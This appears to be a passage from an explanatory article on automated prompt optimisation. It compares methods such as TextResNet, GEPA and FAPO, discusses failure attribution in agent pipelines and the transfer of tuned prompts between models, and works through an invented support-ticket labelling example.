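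In TextResNet, the model that writes the comments decides, for each module, whether the fault lies in the module or in its input. If the module is at fault, the comment stays there and earlier modules receive a signal to change nothing. If the input is at fault, the module keeps its prompt and the comment moves back one step. TextResNet also keeps the text from earlier steps available, and it most often revises the module with the most faults of its own. GEPA also reads each module's records, but by default it revises the modules in turn, regardless of which is at fault.

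Huang and colleagues tested four pipelines built on GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024:

| Method | HotpotQA (F1) | BigCodeBench (programs that pass) | PubMedQA (accuracy) | STaRK (ranking score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 33.9 | 34.2 | 57.3 | 39.8 |
| TextGrad | 24.9 | 35.7 | 57.0 | 41.3 |
| DSPy's MIPRO, instructions only | 44.9 | 33.8 | 60.3 | 41.4 |
| TextResNet | 46.2 | 37.9 | 60.3 | 41.8 |

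TextResNet's 21-point lead over TextGrad on HotpotQA is large partly because TextGrad made that five-module pipeline worse. TextResNet beat MIPRO there by only 1.3 points on 100 test questions, which could easily be luck, and the two were level on PubMedQA. MIPRO doesn't identify which module caused a failure, so careful blame assignment isn't the only way to improve a pipeline.

Huang and colleagues also added TextResNet's parts to TextGrad one at a time. On HotpotQA, keeping the earlier text added 7.3 points, separating the two kinds of fault and routing the comments added 5.6, and choosing modules by their number of faults added 8.5. To test whether faults were attributed correctly, they gave one module inputs that belonged to other questions. At the final module, TextResNet correctly attributed the error to the input 96% of the time. However, an input about an entirely different subject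 is easy to spot, and real errors usually look more plausible.

Models do much worse when they have to find the fault by reading a log. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to name the step that caused a failure. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of cases when logs averaged 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% when logs averaged 29.

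Those scores somewhat understate the models' ability because the test accepts only one answer per failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the agent should have searched the web, while another might think writing code was a reasonable start.

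Editing the suspected step and rerunning the system gives better evidence of a failure's cause than reading the log. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept everything before the suspected step, edited the instruction or plan there and continued the run. These edits turned 18% of failed runs into successes on one set of web and research tasks and 28% on another. They confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes and left the rest undecided.

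Keeping the earlier steps fixed matters because a full rerun can go wrong in a new way. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the same failure came back only 68% of the time. If an error disappears after an edit and a full rerun, the edit may not be the reason. Rerunning whole tasks, even with a critic's advice, repaired at most 6.9% of the failures in three attempts. A single edit at the suspected step, with the earlier steps fixed, repaired 20.2%.

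The support company can do the same by hand. It takes a bad reply, replaces the labels with the correct ones and runs only the reply module, preferably three times. If the replies are now good, the labelling module is at fault.

### When the pipeline itself has to change

Sometimes a pipeline fails because it lacks a step. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of ways to optimise such systems, lists missing validation, routing and intermediate steps as gaps that prompt tuning cannot fill. FAPO can add such steps, but it tries prompt edits first. Kassianik and colleagues compared it with GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 3 12B. The table averages the test scores over the models, with three runs each.

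| Task | Starting pipeline | GEPA | FAPO | What FAPO changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 31.7 | 48.5 | 83.8 | Prompts and pipeline |
| IFBench | 28.3 | 48.5 | 80.7 | Prompts and pipeline |
| HotpotQA | 49.7 | 61.8 | 68.3 | Prompts |
| LiveBench-Math | 37.6 | 52.6 | 62.0 | Prompts |
| PUPA | 74.4 | 90.7 | 94.9 | Prompts |
| AIME | 32.6 | 36.6 | 33.6 | Prompts |

On HoVer, the original pipeline searched Wikipedia three times for evidence. GEPA's prompts added 17 points, so better search queries helped. FAPO added another 35 by searching four or five times. On IFBench, FAPO added code that forces the answer to meet the constraints. The metric checks those same constraints, so the score doesn't measure whether the answers still read well.

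The comparison gives FAPO an advantage, because GEPA could not change the pipeline. Where FAPO changed only prompts, it beat GEPA in nine of twelve comparisons and trailed it on AIME with all three models. Kassianik and colleagues treat AIME as inconclusive, since the gains over the starting prompts were within the noise. FAPO's results varied a lot when it could change the pipeline. With Gemma on IFBench, the standard deviation over three runs was 29 points, because FAPO did not find a useful new step in every run.

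Other evidence suggests a smaller benefit from changing the pipeline. In *Maestro*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2025) present their company's optimiser, which can also change both the pipeline and the prompts. It beat GEPA on IFBench and HotpotQA by an average of 4.9%, and by 2.4% when limited to prompts. *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) points out that a pipeline that looks worse with the first prompts may be better once the prompts improve. A team that chose its pipeline early should therefore compare it with the runner-up again after optimising the prompts.

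### Ten failed tickets

Suppose the support company's current prompt lists the six labels and says that refund requests count as billing up to 30 days after payment and as other after that. It gets 30 of the 40 training tickets right. These are the ten failures (all invented):

| Ticket | Model's answer | Staff's labels | Cause | Could new wording repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You charged me twice and I can't sign in" | "A billing and login issue" | billing, login | Wrong format | Yes |
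| "Please close my account" | "Cancellation (customer is leaving)" | cancellation | Wrong format | Yes |
| "The app crashes whenever I try to log in" | bug | bug, login | Unstated rule | Yes |
| "The password reset page shows an error" | bug | bug, login | Unstated rule | Yes |
| "Pages have been slow since Tuesday" | other | bug | Unstated rule | Yes |
| "Before I cancel, is the annual plan cheaper?" | cancellation | billing | Misread question | Possibly |
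| "I keep getting error 417" | bug | billing (417 means an expired card) | Missing fact | Possibly, if there are few error codes |
| "I paid on 30 January, please refund me", sent on 2 March | billing | other (31 days) | Faulty calculation | Possibly |
| A long ticket that the import script cut short | billing | billing, login | Bad input | No |
| "Please add a dark mode" | feature request | bug, by mistake | Wrong reference answer | No |

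The company should correct the dark-mode label first, which raises the score to 31 out of 40 (77.5%) without changing the prompt. A new prompt could then fix at most eight more tickets, a gain of 20 points to 97.5%. It is more likely to fix five, a gain of 12.5 points to 90%, because there is good experimental evidence only for repairing the format and rule failures.

Even the lower figure assumes that the new prompt breaks none of the tickets that the old prompt got right. The sample of 40 tickets is also small. If five of them are repairable, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be as low as 2 points or as high as 23.

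The estimate also shows which work to do without an optimiser. The company can add the rules its staff already know to the prompt and count the days since payment with a few lines of code. It also has to repair the import script, because otherwise every optimiser will keep learning from tickets with missing endings.

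## Redoing the work when the model changes

An optimiser tunes a prompt to one model, and that model may not last long. Vendors withdraw old versions, and new ones are often better or cheaper. When the support company changes models, it needs to know whether its tuned prompt still beats the plain one. If it doesn't, the company can go back to the shorter prompt. The company also needs to know how much a new search could gain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measure that with a transfer gap:

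$$\Delta = A(M_{\text{new}},\,p^{*}_{\text{old}}) - A(M_{\text{new}},\,p^{*}_{\text{new}})$$

Here A(M, p) is the score of model M with prompt p, and the two prompts are the best ones for the old and the new model. A gap of −5 means a prompt tuned for the new model would score 5 points higher on it than the old prompt. In practice, researchers use the best prompt each search found, so the measured gap depends partly on luck in both searches.

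### Moving tuned prompts between models

In the original GEPA experiments, GPT-4.1 mini gained 9 points overall from prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B, about three quarters of what it gained from prompts optimised for itself. On HoVer, the Qwen3 8B prompts scored higher than GPT-4.1 mini's own (54.7 against 51.7), but on the two maths tests they gave little more than a quarter of the gain from its own prompts.

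*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* covers many more pairs of models. It tests the best prompt for each of seven models, unchanged, on the others. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised the new model's score above the plain prompt, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The most portable prompt was the one for Jev 1.13, a system that picks a move from a list instead of writing text, and it helped all seven other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles with it, compared with 14.5% with the plain prompt and 16.3% with its own best optimised prompt. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the other seven, so a large gain on the old model doesn't mean that the prompt will work well on a new one.

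Wang and colleagues found larger losses on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.7% of the problems with the prompt they tuned for GPT-5, the same as with their default prompt, and 79.5% with a prompt tuned for Llama. GPT-5 lost less, solving 97.0% with Llama's prompt and 99.4% with its own. They tuned the prompts on 50 of the benchmark's own problems, which probably inflates each model's score with its own prompt slightly.

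On some tasks, optimised prompts change a model's answers so little that there is hardly any benefit to transfer to another model. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, ran GEPA separately for 11 models, none newer than 2025, on questions about whether a statement follows from a passage. When they gave each model the prompts written for the others, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, and about 90% of the answers were the same as with the model's plain prompt.

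Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, conclude that GEPA's gains are specific to the model. They tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 for formal algebra proofs and graduate-level science questions, then tested them on GPT-5.4 mini, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A hand-written step-by-step prompt beat GEPA's on both tasks with Claude and on algebra with GLM 5. But all the scores are multiples of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 problems and the margin in each of these three cases was a single problem. GEPA's final prompt never scored below its starting prompt on any of the new models. On algebra, it solved four more problems than the starting prompt with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with three more on DeepSeek. The tests are too small to show whether GEPA's gains carry over to other models.

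### Which parts carry over

Some instructions in a prompt describe the task, and others are there to suit a particular model. *A framework for prompt optimization and translation across foundation models*, which covers 128,000 labelled examples of text and images, reports that instructions about meaning transferred reliably between models, but rules that enforce an output structure and vendor-specific formatting needed adapting.

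The support company's rule "add login whenever the customer cannot sign in" comes from its staff and applies to every model. A prefill works only with some models. Advice such as "check each label twice" may no longer help if it fixed a weakness that the new model doesn't have.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to training, since vendors use different data, human feedback and markers for the parts of a conversation. Llama 3, for example, has a special role for tool calls that GPT models lack. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test which of these differences matters. There is also some evidence, from Cheng, Li and colleagues in *S2LPP*, that small and large models tend to do best with the same prompts. The tasks were question answering and judging whether one sentence implies another. They use the small model to pick a prompt for the large one, which would greatly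 reduce the computation a search needs.

Wang and colleagues propose PromptBridge, which is meant to learn the differences between two models once and reuse them. It tunes a separate prompt for each model on each of 54 programming tasks. GPT-5 then summarises how the new model's prompts differ from the old model's, and uses the summary to rewrite prompts for other tasks. The tuning takes 108 searches, so the method only makes sense for an organisation with a great many prompts to move.

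### Whether stronger models leave less to gain

Much of the evidence that prompt optimisation helps stronger models less comes from models of 2024 and early 2025. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) optimised the system prompt, the general instructions given before any particular task. The search combined and edited sentences from a pool of 9,000 and scored the results on 42 benchmarks. On three open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, a single system prompt for all tasks improved the average score by about 10%, nearly as much as tuning a separate prompt for each task with ProTeGi. According to the introduction, both kinds of tuning had minimal effects on larger models, but according to the abstract, the system prompts generalise across parameter sizes.

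Models that reason before answering also seem to depend less on the prompt. HELM, a Stanford project, ranks models with one fixed prompt per benchmark. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their DSPy study, found that HELM's prompts understated four models' scores by an average of 4 percentage points over seven benchmarks. The gap was about 5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and 2 for o3-mini, the only one that reasons by default. As in the later version, asking for reasoning accounted for nearly all of the gain in the first three models. It didn't help o3-mini, whose gain came from DSPy's layout alone.

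The trend differs between model families. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) had six models write 218 Python functions using five standard prompting techniques. GPT-4o gained less from the techniques than GPT-3.5 did, and they sometimes made its results worse. Qwen2.5 7B gained substantially from worked examples, as Qwen2 7B had. The two Qwen models are the same size, though, and a newer model is not always much stronger.

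*PRIME* (2026) reports that its smallest model, Qwen3-8B, gained most from a structured prompt, a relative gain of 245%. That figure overstates the pattern because the model's starting score was low. Its score rose by 59.5 points, from 24.3% to 83.8%, while the average gain over all the models was 52.6 points. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) lists earlier studies with conflicting results, including one in which GPT-4 benefited most from reasoning prompts and another in which older techniques helped advanced models little or hurt them.

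In tests on models from 2026, the gains from optimisation don't simply shrink as models get stronger either. In the chess benchmark, no optimiser raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, although it solved only 31.7% of the puzzles, and adding bootstrapped demonstrations cut its score to 23.2%. But GPT-4o mini, the weakest model at 5.8%, also gained almost nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising 7.6 points from 26.3%.

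Yang and Li found that most of their optimisers did not help strong models. Qwen3.8-flash already solved all 60 problems from two years of the AIME, so no prompt could raise its score. On 190 graduate-level science questions it scored about 87%, and GEPA tried 28 revisions without accepting any. They think the model lacked knowledge, which a prompt search is unlikely to supply. On their financial-analysis task, GEPA gained 0.14 with GPT-6 but only 0.002 with Qwen3.8-flash, although the two models started at similar scores. The test was small, but one would expect the opposite result if better models always left less room for improvement.

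Wording can still affect a strong model's results. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave GPT-5.5 five hard programming tasks in nine styles of prompt, with nine runs each. Style had a statistically significant effect on two of the five tasks. On one of those, average scores ranged from 57.7 for a prompt written as a lesson to 79.4 for one that told the model it was competing against other solvers. No style was best on every task, and each style had only one prompt per task, so the differences may come from the particular wording rather than the style.

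The clearest gains on recent models come from tasks with rules that must be supplied to the model, such as UiPath's insurance and calendar agents and the nurses' scheme for marking up handover conversations. A stronger model may guess the format of a label correctly more often, but it still needs to be given a company's own rules, such as filing a slow page under "bug".

No one seems to have published a controlled test of a prompt optimiser on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. Yu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to write prompts for a weaker model, so their results don't show how much Opus 5 itself would gain from a better prompt. Typical gains quoted for the strongest models are extrapolations from smaller or older ones.

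### Changing the model or changing the prompt

Wang and colleagues also tested moving prompts from GPT-4o to three other models on five sets of programming problems. Their "direct transfer" prompt is an untuned default prompt used with GPT-4o, so the results measure the value of adapting a prompt more than the loss of an earlier gain. The table gives the unweighted average of the five accuracy scores. GPT-4o averaged 45.1%.

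| Prompt | o3 | o4-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's prompt, unchanged | 63.5% | 65.1% | 37.2% |
| One rewrite by GPT-5 | 62.7% | 67.8% | 40.6% |
| MIPROv2 | 60.2% | 66.7% | 39.7% |
| GEPA | 65.1% | 69.5% | 22.6% |
| PromptBridge | 69.0% | 70.7% | 42.6% |

Changing the model moved the average by between −8 and +20 points. Adapting the prompt with PromptBridge then added about 5.5 points on each model. The other methods gained less, and five of their nine results are below the unchanged prompt or less than 2 points above it. GEPA and MIPROv2 were at a disadvantage because they learned from other programming problems. MIPROv2's metric also measured how closely an answer resembled the reference text, not whether the program worked.

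Better data didn't always help. When Wang and colleagues repeated the searches with 50 questions from each test, GEPA averaged 69.2% on o4-mini, but MIPROv2's average fell to 52.9%, well below the unchanged prompt's. Most of that fall came from one test, where its score dropped from 79.1% to 16.0%. A drop that large looks like a broken answer format. Running the old prompt alongside the new one would easily catch it.

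A better model usually costs more, so tuning the prompt for a cheaper one can save money. In the chess benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4% of the puzzles with the plain prompt, at $9.16 per 1,000 calls. Flash Lite solved 26.3% at $0.17, and tuning raised that to 33.9%. No prompt brought Flash Lite near Flash's score, but tuning raised it above GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $1.92. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91% on a bracket-matching puzzle with a tuned prompting method. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.5% without the method and 80% with it, although the method had been tuned only on Flash.

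A team that compares models should therefore give each one a reasonable prompt first. Under HELM's fixed prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84.0% on grade-school maths and GPT-4o scored 81.1%. With the best prompt for each, GPT-4o led with 90.7% to Gemini's 84.2%. Aali and colleagues report two other reversals, both closer to ties.

### A routine for the switch

The labelled tickets, the metric and the written rules for labelling don't depend on the model, so the support company keeps all of them. The prompt is the part it may have to replace. Suppose that it moves to a new model with its 30 validation tickets:

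1. It runs three prompts on the new model: the plain one, the old tuned one, and a trimmed version that keeps the house rules and the output format but drops prefills, general advice and demonstrations.
2. It reruns the old prompt on the old model on the same day. Yang and Li found that one model's scores drifted by 0.028 between days, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only about 0.007 within a day.
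3. It checks which model answered. During outages, a service through which Yang and Li reached their models silently sent requests to a substitute. They now compare the model name in every response with the one they asked for.
4. It keeps the shortest prompt that does as well as the best one, and reads that prompt's failures.
5. It starts a new search only if a better prompt could fix several of those failures and the headroom test finds a gain that holds up on fresh tickets.

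In an invented example, the plain prompt gets 20 of the 30 tickets right and the other two get 26 each. If the trimmed prompt fixes six tickets and breaks none, which would rarely happen by chance, the house rules still help. The company drops the rest of the old prompt. Of the four remaining failures, two have the wrong reference label and one is a ticket that the import script cut short. That leaves at most one ticket for an optimiser to fix, so the company stops after 90 rollouts on the new model instead of the 620 or more that a search would take.

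If the trimmed prompt had scored well below the old one, the dropped text would have been helping the new model too, and the company could put it back a section at a time. If all three prompts had done badly, with failures that pointed to unstated rules or a bad format, a new search would make sense. It should start from the trimmed prompt, because the old one would carry over whatever the last model needed. The company should also add recent tickets to the test set before it measures the winner, since customers' problems will have changed along with the model.
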